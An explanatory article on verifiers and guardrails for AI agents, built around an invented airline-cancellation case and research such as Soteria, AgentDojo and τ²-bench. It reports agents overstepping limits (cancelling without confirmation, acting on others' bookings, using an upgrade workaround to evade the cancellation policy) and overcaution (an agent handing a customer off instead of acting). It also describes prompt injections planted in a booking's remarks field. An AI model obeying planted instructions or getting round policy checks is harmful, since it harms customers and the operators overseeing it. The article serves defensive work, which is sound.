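# Verifiers for AI agent pipelines: checking plans, tool calls, tool results, outputs and memory writes

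## What are the checks around an AI agent, and where do they sit?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. Given a user's goal, the model drafts a plan and makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function, such as a database lookup or a payment, with stated arguments. It then reads what the tool returns, called the observation, and repeats the process until it can answer. Many agents also perform memory writes, which store facts or preferences that later sessions can retrieve.

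A verifier is a component, separate from the acting model, that checks one thing passing through this loop and returns a verdict. The most familiar kind is the guardrail, which screens text entering or leaving a model. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that screening text is not enough once an agent has tools. A check then also needs the tool call's arguments, the state of the system the call will change, and the call's effects. They borrow a principle from classical computer security, complete mediation, under which a system authorises every sensitive action at the point of use. For a tool call, this means a gate, which is a verifier that must approve the action before it runs.

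### The airline case

One invented case runs through all that follows. A customer writes to an airline's support agent: cancel the booking I made yesterday, refund it, and remember that I like aisle seats. The ticket is basic economy and the booking is 26 hours old. The airline's domain policy, its written rules for the agent, has five that matter here:

- The agent may cancel a basic economy booking only within 24 hours of purchase.
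- A refund follows a permitted cancellation and goes to the original card.
- Before any change, the agent describes it and the customer confirms.
- The agent touches only the customer's own bookings.
- The agent may store preferences that the customer states, and nothing else.

The agent has four tools. `get_booking` reads a record, `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund` make changes, and `save_note` writes to memory. `cancel_booking` is policy-permissive because it cancels any booking whose number it receives, however old the booking is. In a correct run, the agent leaves the booking unchanged, explains the 24-hour limit, and saves the seat preference to memory. The agent can go wrong at five points in the loop, and a check can sit at each.

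| Point in the loop | What a check there should catch | What can go wrong for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Missing steps, wrong order, forbidden steps | The plan goes straight to cancelling and refunding, with no step that looks up the booking's age |
| Tool call | Malformed or unauthorised calls, and calls that the policy forbids in the current state | The model calls `cancel_booking`, correctly filled in, on a booking two hours too old |
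| Observation | Missing, stale or wrong results, and instructions hidden in them | `get_booking` gives the purchase time without a time zone, and the model reads 26 hours as 21 |
| Answer | Claims that the run does not support, and private data | The agent writes that the refund is on its way, though no refund went through |
| Memory write | False, private or planted notes | The agent stores "may cancel after 24 hours" beside the seat preference |

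### How researchers test the checks

The 24-hour rule comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the structure τ-bench shares with its successors: a domain such as airline or retail, a database, tools that read and change it, a written policy, and a set of tasks. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state a correct run would have left. In airline and retail, the agent must also have told the customer certain facts. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a run in these domains succeeds only if it meets both conditions.

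*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept those two domains, airline and retail, and added telecom, where the simulated customer has tools too. For example, the agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. Airline has 50 tasks over 2,000 reservations, and retail has 115 tasks. Telecom has 114 tasks, sampled from 2,285 that a program assembled from smaller problems. Telecom scoring uses assertions about the final state, such as that the phone has service.

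Scores on these benchmarks are somewhat noisy because the simulated customer makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues put its error rate at 40% in τ-bench's retail domain and 16% in telecom, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%.

The latest release of the task set also includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), so older and newer scores are not strictly comparable. Scoring the final state has a deeper limitation, because an agent that makes a permitted cancellation without asking the customer leaves the same database as one that asked.

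AgentDojo tests attacks. Its subject is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, so as to redirect it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four environments (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and crossed every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

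In one of these 629 cases, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and the attacker wants the most expensive one in Paris. After the run, one fixed program inspects the environment to check whether the user's task was completed, and another does the same for the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the scorer because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the scorer. Researchers test a gate by inserting it before tool execution and rerunning the tasks, as *StepGuard* (2026) does with a guard model.

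The metrics that recur are these:

- Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal.
- Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any harmful side effect.
- A false block is a verifier's refusal of something legitimate.
- Conformance is the share of runs with no violation of the encoded rules.
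- Safe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without any violation.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, write the last of these as

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \text{ completed correctly and } \pi_t \models \varphi\}|}{|T|}$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks, $\pi_t$ is the sequence of actions on task $t$, $\varphi$ is the safety property, and $\models$ means "satisfies". The distinction from conformance matters because blocking a bad action does not complete the task. A gate that blocked every write would have perfect conformance and be close to useless.

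### Mistakes and attacks

Some errors come from the agent itself. Those listed in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) include choosing the wrong tool, passing the wrong arguments, making an unnecessary call and failing to make a necessary one. A gate on tool calls can't catch a missing call because it has no request to inspect. A check on the plan or the answer is more likely to catch it.

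In the *LEANGUARD* (2026) breakdown for τ²-bench, the largest group is 572 authorisation failures. Of these, 338 calls wrote data without the customer's confirmation and 268 acted on something the customer did not own (some did both). Another 551 calls were invalid, nearly all by telecom agents that tried to operate the customer's phone themselves. None of these calls involved an attacker.

Suppose that a travel agency can write in the remarks field of a booking, and plants a line there telling the agent to cancel the customer's other booking, bought three hours ago. If the model obeys, the call is correctly formatted, and the booking it cancels belongs to the customer and is well under 24 hours old. That leaves only the confirmation step to stop it, and a customer who has just asked for a cancellation may say yes without noticing which booking is being cancelled. Provenance, the record of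 where a value came from, reveals the problem, because the booking number came from the remarks field and the customer never mentioned it. A detector for planted instructions has the opposite weakness. It lets the 26-hour cancellation through because that record contains no planted instructions.

This is why one check rarely works for both problems, and some evidence suggests that they move in opposite directions as models improve. In the unguarded τ²-bench runs of *LEANGUARD*, a judge model flagged 14.4% and 15.4% of episodes for the two smallest models and between 5.1% and 7.6% for the three larger ones. On DTap, its other test set, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 46.7% for a 0.8-billion-parameter model to 74.4% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a similar pattern with injections in *AgentDojo*, where weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's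 task even when the injection had worked on them. Nine billion parameters is small by current standards and AgentDojo's first results date from 2024, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, and it may not hold for models trained to resist attacks.

A check tuned to one kind of attack can fail on another. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested guard models that were good at spotting harmful tool calls when the user had asked for the harm. Most did much worse when the harm came from a prompt injection. Several also flagged harmless calls just because an injection appeared earlier in the conversation, so in deployment they would block those calls by mistake.

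### Why a rule in the system prompt is not a check

The airline should write its policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, because a model given the limit will presumably propose fewer late cancellations. But the model is then responsible for applying the rule, and it may make mistakes. When Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification in June 2026, it called system prompts useful but unenforceable, because the instruction is in the same stream of text as user input, tool results and anything an attacker has inserted.

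τ²-bench offers a rough measure of the gap. Every agent there has the policy document, and the judge in *LEANGUARD* still flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes overall. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tried the comparison directly, giving a model a text to summarise with an injected tool call inside. The model made the attacker's call in 20 of 144 samples without a warning in the prompt and in 18 of 144 with one. I would not lean on this

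 result alone: the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the samples were too few to exclude a moderate effect. The structural point is stronger. An attacker who persuades the model still has to get past a gate that never took part in the conversation.

### Kinds of verifier

Five kinds of verifier appear in the literature, often in combination.

- A schema check looks at form: whether the tool exists, whether the required fields are there, whether a date is a date. It rejects a `cancel_booking` call that has no booking number.
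- A deterministic rule is ordinary code that computes a verdict from the call and the current state, for example that the present time minus the purchase time is at most 24 hours. The same input always gets the same verdict.
- A formal proof shows mathematically that a plan or a program satisfies a stated property in every case that the formal description covers, for example that no path reaches `issue_refund` without a permitted cancellation before it.
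- A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a score, such as how likely it is that a passage contains an injected instruction. Someone then has to choose the threshold.
- A judge model is a language model that receives the rule and the proposed action and decides whether the action is acceptable. It can deal with a customer who pleads a family emergency, where the 24-hour formula has nothing to offer.

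The checks near the top of this list are predictable but cover only what someone has specified exactly. Classifiers and judges cover more cases but with weaker guarantees, and a judge that reads the attacker's text can be manipulated by it too. Dantas and colleagues regard this trade-off between soundness and scale as the field's central unresolved one. About a third of the studies they reviewed use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, and about a quarter use heuristic methods such as judge models.

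Combining different kinds of check reduces the trade-off somewhat. In *LEANGUARD*, a schema rule rejects an unknown tool, and a separate test on the current state rejects a request to cancel a flight that has already left. The state test enforces a precondition, which must be true before a tool runs, whereas a postcondition must be true of the tool's result. Microsoft's specification lets classifiers and judge models supply evidence to a policy engine, which returns the verdict.

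### Verdicts, and what happens when the verifier breaks

A verifier can allow what it checks, block it with a reason, repair it, or ask a human. The names for these actions vary by product. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, documentation for a Python agent library, lists allow, block, redact, retry and defer for approval.

When a check blocks a tool call, giving the reason helps because the model can use it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can attach a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that denies a call can return an explanation to the model. For the airline, "booking is 26 hours old, limit is 24" lets the agent tell the customer the real reason, whereas a refusal with no explanation might only lead it to try another route. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the gate passes the call, blocks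 it or returns corrective feedback, and the agent may retry. Once the retries run out, the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history.

A verifier can repair small defects itself, for example by stripping a card number from a memory note, but it is better to ask a human about actions that are hard to undo. In the order-cancellation example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run pauses, the application saves its state, and the same run resumes once someone has approved or rejected the call. OpenAI also advises placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because its input guardrails cover only the first agent in a chain and its output guardrails cover only the agent that gives the final answer.

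Verifiers are software, so they also crash and time out. A fail-open design lets the action go ahead when that happens, and a fail-closed design stops it. In Claude Code, if a hook times out, crashes or has a mistyped path, the call continues to the permission step by default. Even exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, normally lets the action proceed; a hook has to exit with code 2 to block it. Developers can reverse the default for command and HTTP hooks by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. Microsoft's specification requires fail-closed handling, and OpenAI recommends it for sensitive cybersecurity work. The drawback of failing closed is that a broken checker stops every legitimate refund. For the airline, it would be sensible to fail open on seat map lookups and closed on `issue_refund`.

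### A control for every input surface

Amazon's guidance for agent builders shows how an organisation might decide where to put all this. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, from the company's cloud division, lists five surfaces through which data reaches an agent's context:

- direct user messages
- tool outputs
- messages from other agents
- retrieved external content, such as web pages and documents
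- memory reads

Builders map each agent's surfaces, assign a control to each one, and flag any without a control, because a single unvalidated surface is enough to let hostile text in. AWS says teams most often miss retrieved external content. For that surface, it prescribes a prompt-attack detector that returns either allow or deny, and limiting retrieval to approved sources where feasible. For content filters in lower-risk applications, it suggests a mode that returns confidence scores and leaves the decision to the application. It also warns that vague filter definitions cause false blocks, and that teams then tend to weaken the guardrail or turn it off.

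A companion page, AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, covers an agent's outputs (answers to users, messages to other agents, memory writes and audit logs), with a filter for personal data and credentials on each. At the lowest of the page's five maturity levels, an organisation checks user messages at most and relies on prompting the model to filter its own output.

For the airline, the remarks field in a booking counts as tool output, and a note saved last month counts as a memory read. Amazon's surfaces therefore cover the observation, and its outbound paths cover the answer and the memory write. Amazon covers the tool call in separate guidance on validating parameters. Microsoft places the guardrails of its Foundry platform at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Neither company lists the plan separately. The closest match is a check in Microsoft's Agent Control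 Specification that inspects the model's response before the software acts on it. A written plan would at least pass through that check.

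## Can an agent's plan be verified before any step runs?

A verifier can check an agent's plan before any step runs, but only if the agent first writes the plan in a form that a program can read.

A gate on tool calls can check only the proposed call and, at best, a log of earlier calls. That is enough to enforce some rules about order. If an airline requires a lookup before every cancellation, the gate can search the log for one. But it can't catch a missing call, such as a refund that is due after a permitted cancellation but that the agent never issues. It also can't warn that a later step will be blocked. If the agent cancels a flight in order to rebook the customer, and the policy forbids the rebooking, the gate blocks the rebooking only after the customer has lost the original seat. A check on the whole plan can catch both problems before the booking is changed.

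In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, a theorem prover checks it against the domain policy, and a monitor keeps checking while the agent works. Each domain needs a contract for every tool (its precondition and postcondition), a set of policy rules in first-order logic, and a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. A language model drafts the contracts and rules, and people correct them.

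### The plan as a graph

The model writes its plan in a small language that resembles Python. Soteria treats the plan as a guarded transition system, a directed graph whose nodes are states (stages of the procedure) and whose edges are transitions between them. Each transition has at most one action, usually a tool call, and can fire only if its guard, a condition on the data collected so far, is true. The plan ends either in an accepting state (the task is done) or in a halting state (the agent can't safely continue).

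He and colleagues work through a faulty cancellation plan. Their airline has a rule that the invented one lacks: before cancelling, the agent must check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. It also has two more read-only tools, here `check_no_flown` and `hours_difference`. With the invented airline's names for the other tools, the plan looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
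|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | `get_booking` returns the record | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | `hours_difference` returns the hours since purchase, stored as `hrs` | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if `hrs` ≤ 24, NOT_PERMITTED if `hrs` > 24 |
| DO_CANCEL | `cancel_booking` | DONE |
| DONE | none (accepting) | |
| NOT_PERMITTED | none (halting) | |

This plan handles the age limit correctly and would leave the 26-hour booking alone. Its fault is that it never calls `check_no_flown`.

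### Three checks

Nothing has run yet, so the verifier has no booking age to work with. Instead it computes a symbolic state $\Sigma(s)$ for each state $s$. This is a logical formula covering every combination of values that the plan's variables could have on arrival there. Along an edge from $s$ to $s'$ with guard $g$, the verifier passes on

$$\Sigma_{s \to s'}(s') = \delta(\Sigma(s) \land g)$$

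where $\delta$ adds whatever the action establishes. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, for example. Where several edges lead into one state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". In the faulty plan, the formula at CHECK_RULES consists of the postconditions of `get_booking` and `hours_difference`, and the formula at DO_CANCEL is the same with `hrs` ≤ 24 added.

The tool-contract check asks whether every call in the plan meets its tool's precondition. For a call to tool $a$ with arguments $\vec{v}$, the prover has to show that

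$$\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(\vec{v})$$

The progress check looks for places where the plan could get stuck. Every non-terminal state must be reachable, so its formula must have at least one solution. Wherever the plan branches, the guards must also cover every case:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n)$$

The faulty plan passes because any number is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written the conditions as `hrs` < 24 and `hrs` > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither, and the plan would fail the check.

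Policy compliance depends on the whole sequence of calls, so the verifier needs a history. It keeps this history in a "ghost state", which exists only inside the proof and contains a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that a rule mentions, and a provenance map listing the tools whose results fed into each variable. With the provenance map, a rule can require that a refund amount come from the booking record rather than be made up by the model.

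The flown-status rule, in this notation, is

$$\forall c \in \text{cancel}.\; \exists c' \in \text{flown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\land\, c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \,\land\, c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

The rule requires every cancellation to follow a flown-status check on the same booking that found nothing flown. Soteria translates the rule into an assertion over the ghost logs, places it at every terminal state, and passes the result to Dafny, an automated program verifier. On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry but the flown-status log is empty, so the assertion is false and Dafny reports an error. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, there is no cancellation, so the assertion holds trivially, but the plan is still rejected because one path failed.

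Adding the missing call doesn't fully repair the plan, because the rule also requires the result to show that no part of the trip has been flown. The prover has to account for both possible results, so the repaired plan must branch on the result and cancel only if no part has been flown.

### Repair, retry and the monitor

When a proof fails, Soteria gives the planning model the name of the failing rule and advice on that type of mistake. The model then tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If the proof still fails, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and adds the unproved rules to the agent's prompt as warnings.

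Soteria is much more likely to fully verify a plan that uses sub-plans. The verifier treats a finished sub-plan like a tool and checks only its contract, which reduces how much the model has to write and the prover has to prove. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans cut the median plan from 11 states to 8. Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

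A proof about the plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, though. By default, the model that executes the plan sees a list of the remaining steps but can still make other calls. For example, once `hours_difference` returns 26, the cancellation branch disappears from the list, but the model could still call `cancel_booking`. Soteria therefore places a gate called the SpecMonitor before every tool. The monitor appends the proposed call to the log of real calls and evaluates the rules on the extended log. If a rule fails, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. This check steps through the log without any theorem proving, so the delay is negligible. After the call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if the result doesn't satisfy it.

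A strict mode for high-stakes work runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits at the current state. This is safer but less flexible. If the customer asks about a second booking while the plan is at DO_CANCEL, strict mode blocks that harmless lookup, whereas the monitor would allow it.

### Results

He and colleagues ran 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as editing files and documents. They used four models, with one attempt per task and low reasoning effort where the setting existed. They compared Soteria with four alternatives: the same models with no guardrail, NeMo Guardrails (a judge model before each call), AgentSpec (a rule monitor loaded with the same rules) and Agent Behavioral Contracts (contracts checked at runtime). The table gives safe success rates, with the best alternative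 before the arrow and Soteria after it.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria's rate is on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Its conformance was 100% in all twelve combinations, and no other system exceeded 93%. This is a much better result than in some other work, where blocking bad calls left few tasks finished.

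The biggest gain, for Opus on retail, came mostly from getting the model to act rather than from stopping bad actions. Without a guardrail, Opus made the expected change in 57% of the retail tasks that needed one. In one exchange request, it made eleven calls to collect information and then handed the customer to a human. With a plan that named the next write and its arguments, it always made the expected change. This suggests that a verified plan can help a cautious model as much as a reckless one.

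Soteria's results on Toolathlon are less favorable. It completed 18.6% of the tasks, all without a violation. Unguarded Opus completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% of all tasks without a violation. Whether avoiding violations justifies completing fewer tasks depends on the rules, and some only require minor procedural steps, such as listing a directory before writing to it.

Checking a plan can enforce rules that a gate can't, such as a Toolathlon rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A gate can require a read before the write, but it can't make the agent do anything afterwards. In one unguarded run, Gemini fetched some data, wrote a CSV file and stopped without reading it back. Soteria requires the read-back on every path to an accepting state, and checks again for unmet obligations at the end of the task.

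Soteria costs more than running with no guardrail in conversational tasks, because the agent writes a new plan at every turn. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without it. With Opus, it cost 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, Opus was cheaper with Soteria (43 cents against 97) because it wasted fewer steps.

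### How much of this comes from verifying the plan?

Surprisingly little of the conformance does. He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations, safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations, safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan, no sub-plans | 13, 44% | 27, 32% |
| With plan verification | 10, 46% | 24, 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12, 50% | 22, 38% |
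| With the monitor as well | 0, 60% | 0, 62% |

Plan verification alone removed three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. This makes sense because the executing model may ignore the plan. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both before and after the monitor was added, but many of the earlier completions contained a violation.

The ablation doesn't include the monitor without a plan, which is the comparison an airline with a limited budget would want. AgentSpec comes closest, with 50% and 36% safe success for these two models, but it also let 8 and 14 violations through, so it isn't an exact substitute. A repeat of the GPT-5.4-mini airline test narrows the gap further. Over five runs with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's advantage over a plain rule monitor is therefore unproven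 for that model. The much larger gaps for Haiku and Opus are harder to attribute to chance, although they come from single runs.

The 100% conformance is close to automatic for rules about what may come before a call, because the same formulas block calls at runtime and score the run afterwards. How much the figure means therefore depends on whether the formulas are right. He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results, but a new deployment wouldn't have the benefit of such an audit on its first day.

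None of the 24 airline formulas in the final list requires the customer's confirmation, because the formulas cover only tool calls and customers confirm in the chat. A run can therefore have perfect conformance and still cancel a booking without asking the customer.

Another gap is in He and colleagues' cancellation formula. One unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which the airline allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. τ²-bench gave full credit, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their formula would still pass an agent that upgraded, looked the booking up again and ran the flown-status check, because the formula accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class.

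### Other ways to check a plan

An older approach leaves the planning to conventional software instead of the language model. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for classical planning software. A human expert writes a domain file that lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. GPT-4, given a worked example, writes a problem file with the starting state and the goal, and a conventional planner searches for a solution. The researchers tested this on 20 tasks in each of seven robot-planning domains. In Blocksworld, where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, the method found an optimal plan for 90% of tasks, compared with 15% when GPT-4 planned by itself from the same kind of example. It solved none of the tasks in a domain about painting floor tiles, because the problem files left out facts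 such as which tiles were connected.

The plan is guaranteed to reach the goal by legal steps, but only in the world that the two files describe. The problem file is the more likely of the two to be wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a later benchmark on which 96.1% of GPT-4o's PDDL problems were well formed but only 24.8% described the intended task. The airline example has a more basic obstacle, because a classical planner needs the starting state before it begins, and the agent learns the booking's age only by looking it up.

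Language models have also become better planners. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, reported that models given only suitable prompting beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks. That weakens the case for handing the planning to other software, but each plan still needs a check, because a good average score doesn't guarantee that this particular plan includes the flown-status step.

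In model checking, the language model writes the plan and a model checker tests it. The checker explores every state that a system can reach and compares each with a formal requirement. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies this to everyday plans such as cooking dinner or scheduling a week. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The user confirms each rule in English and can mark it as strict or flexible. GPT-4 also translates the plan, the model checker lists any rules it breaks, and the planner gets up to three attempts.

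A clean verdict means that the translated plan satisfies the translated rules that the checker applied. It sometimes skips flexible ones, and either translation can be wrong. One of the paper's own templates shows how easily this happens. The rule that meatballs must not be cooked until the ingredients are mixed becomes

$$G(\neg\text{brown} \; U \; \text{mix})$$

Because of the G, the "until" condition has to hold again at every moment, so the formula allows browning only while mixing continues. The intended rule has no G, but a user who sees the English version wouldn't notice the difference.

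The evaluation of VeriPlan doesn't show how often such errors matter, because Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many plans were correct. They had twelve people rate how good the plans seemed, and the ratings were higher with the full system than with the bare model. The plans also had no branches, so they couldn't express "cancel if under 24 hours, otherwise explain", which is most of what the airline needs. Nothing checked the steps as someone carried them out.

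The planner can also write the tests. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, in which the planning model splits a task into subtasks and attaches checks to each one. Some checks are Python assertions, and others are criteria in English for a judge model. If any check fails, the subtask runs again, up to three attempts by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 40.5% of a hard set of programming tasks, compared with 36.5% for GPT-4.1 working alone with tools and 28.4% for a similar multi-agent system with a generic judge. The specific checks seem to help mainly by improving the second plan, since replanning added about nine percentage points for VeriMAP on these tasks and nothing for the system with the generic judge.

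These checks run on a subtask's output, which is fine for code in a sandbox but too late to stop a wrong refund. The same model also writes both the plan and the checks, so if it has misunderstood the 24-hour rule, the checks will probably contain the same mistake.

The easiest way to check a plan is to ask another language model to criticise it. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had a judge model mark unnecessary or missing steps and a planner model revise the sequence, for up to five rounds. They tested this on 100 recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulator, with errors labelled by hand. Depending on the pair of models, the judge found 62% to 90% of the errors, and 80% to 100% of its objections were justified. Simple hand-written rules found 22% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 almost never raised a false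 alarm but missed about a third of the errors, while GPT o4-mini found the most errors but raised more false alarms.

The process settled within three rounds in 96.5% of cases, but this means only that the judge had no more objections. A judge that misses a tenth of the errors will also approve plans that contain them. False alarms are a bigger concern for an agent that must follow a policy, because the judges sometimes marked necessary preparation as redundant, and the method explicitly aims for the shortest plan that reaches the goal. A flown-status check changes nothing and returns "no flights flown" most of the time, so it is the sort of step a judge might cut. Hariharan and colleagues didn't test live agents or written policies, so how often this would happen is unknown. A judge is still useful for plans that no formula covers, if it can add objections but can't delete steps that a rule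 requires.

### Where plan verification runs out

An agent's actions often depend on results it doesn't have yet. Soteria handles this with branches, which work when someone can list the possible outcomes in advance, such as whether a booking is under 24 hours old. Branches work less well when the customer changes their mind or the next step depends on free text. For such cases, a plan can include a step in which a language model makes a choice that must meet a stated condition, such as picking a flight from a list. The proof assumes that the choice meets this condition, and Soteria tests it at runtime. Plans also can't loop back to an earlier state, so they can't directly express "keep searching until a seat turns up". According to Dantas and colleagues, the underlying conflict is that a static check needs a finite plan fixed in advance, while a runtime monitor can't assess actions the model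 hasn't generated yet.

Every proof also depends on the tool contracts. If a missing time zone makes `hours_difference` return 21 instead of 26, the postcondition still holds because 21 is a valid output. The plan then takes the cancellation branch, and the monitor approves the call because it reads the same 21. If a tool visibly breaks its contract, for instance by reporting a successful cancellation while the booking is still active, Soteria aborts, but only after the call has run.

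The provenance map is similarly coarse. It records which tool a value came from but not which field, so a booking number that an attacker planted in the remarks field carries the same label as a genuine one.

Size is the remaining limit, and it affects model checking most. If each step of a plan can leave one yes-or-no fact either way, ten steps give 1,024 possible states and thirty give more than a billion. The cost of checking a temporal formula $\varphi$ against a model $M$ is

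$$|M| \cdot 2^{O(|\varphi|)}$$

so it rises in proportion to the number of states and exponentially with the length of the formula. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task may need hundreds. Several agents acting at once make the problem harder still.

Some checks handle larger plans with less computation. AgentProof, a tool in the same review, tests workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if developers settle the workflow before deployment. Soteria avoids listing states by reasoning about formulas, and its sub-plans keep each proof small, though the prover can still exceed its limit of ten seconds per state. Dantas and colleagues suggest verifying only the safety-critical stretches of a long plan, but nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. Verifying only those stretches may be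 enough for an airline in practice, since only the handful of steps around `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund` need a proof.

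## What should be checked in a tool call before it executes?

Suppose that the airline has no plan verifier, or that the model has ignored its plan, and the model proposes this call:

```json
{"name": "cancel_booking", "arguments": {"booking_id": "K7Q2MD"}}
```

A schema check correctly passes this call because the tool exists, the one required field is present, and the booking number has the right format. The booking also belongs to the customer, who has just asked to cancel it. The problem is that the booking is 26 hours old, which the call doesn't show.

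If an agent tries to cancel a booking against the rules, a self-enforcing tool checks the rule, returns an error and changes nothing, while a policy-permissive tool cancels the booking and reports success. The τ-bench airline tools are policy-permissive. Their policy document, reprinted in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), warns that the API doesn't check the cancellation rules and that the agent must do so before calling it.

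If the airline can edit `cancel_booking`, the simplest fix is to put the 24-hour rule inside it. A gate is for cases where that isn't possible, for example because human supervisors use the same function to make exceptions.

### Nine checks

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the hardest.

| Check | What it has to read | Error it catches for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Types and required fields | The tool's schema | `cancel_booking` arrives without a booking number |
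| Ranges and formats | The schema | `issue_refund` asks for a negative amount |
| Existence of the record | The database | The model gets one character of the booking number wrong |
| The user's right to act on it | The database and the login session | The number belongs to another passenger |
| Origin of each argument | The provenance record | The number came from the remarks field |
| Whether the current state permits the change | The database and the clock | The booking is 26 hours old |
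| Confirmation | The conversation | The customer only asked what a cancellation would cost |
| Repetition | The log of earlier calls | The model issues a second refund after the first call timed out |
| Freshness of earlier data | The database at the moment of writing | The booking was 23 hours and 55 minutes old at lookup, and the customer took ten minutes to say yes |

The easiest thing to enforce is the form of the arguments. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends enforcing it in two places. Strict tool use restricts the model's decoding so that it can only generate arguments that fit the schema. Code around the tool then checks what strict tool use can't, such as relations between fields. AWS puts business rules, such as a payment limit, in a gateway in front of the tool, where a company can change them without redeploying the tool.

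The ownership check should take the customer's identity from the login session. If it uses a customer ID that the model supplies, anyone who types in another customer's ID will pass. The check should also cover read-only tools, because disclosing data can do harm even when nothing in the database changes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail test in which an agent looked up an order and disclosed its details before verifying who was asking, even though a judge model was screening its calls.

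### Where an argument came from

A provenance check needs a label on every value. In PACT, the system in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), the label lists the sources that contributed to the value, its trust level, and any open obligations. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all their sources and open obligations and takes the lower of the two trust levels. A refund amount calculated from a trusted fare and an untrusted figure would therefore count as untrusted.

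Before the call runs, a monitor compares each argument's label with a contract for that argument. The airline could require that a booking number come from the customer or from the bookings listed in the customer's profile, and a number from the remarks field would then fail. When the system can't trace a value, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) labels its source unknown and treats the value as hostile.

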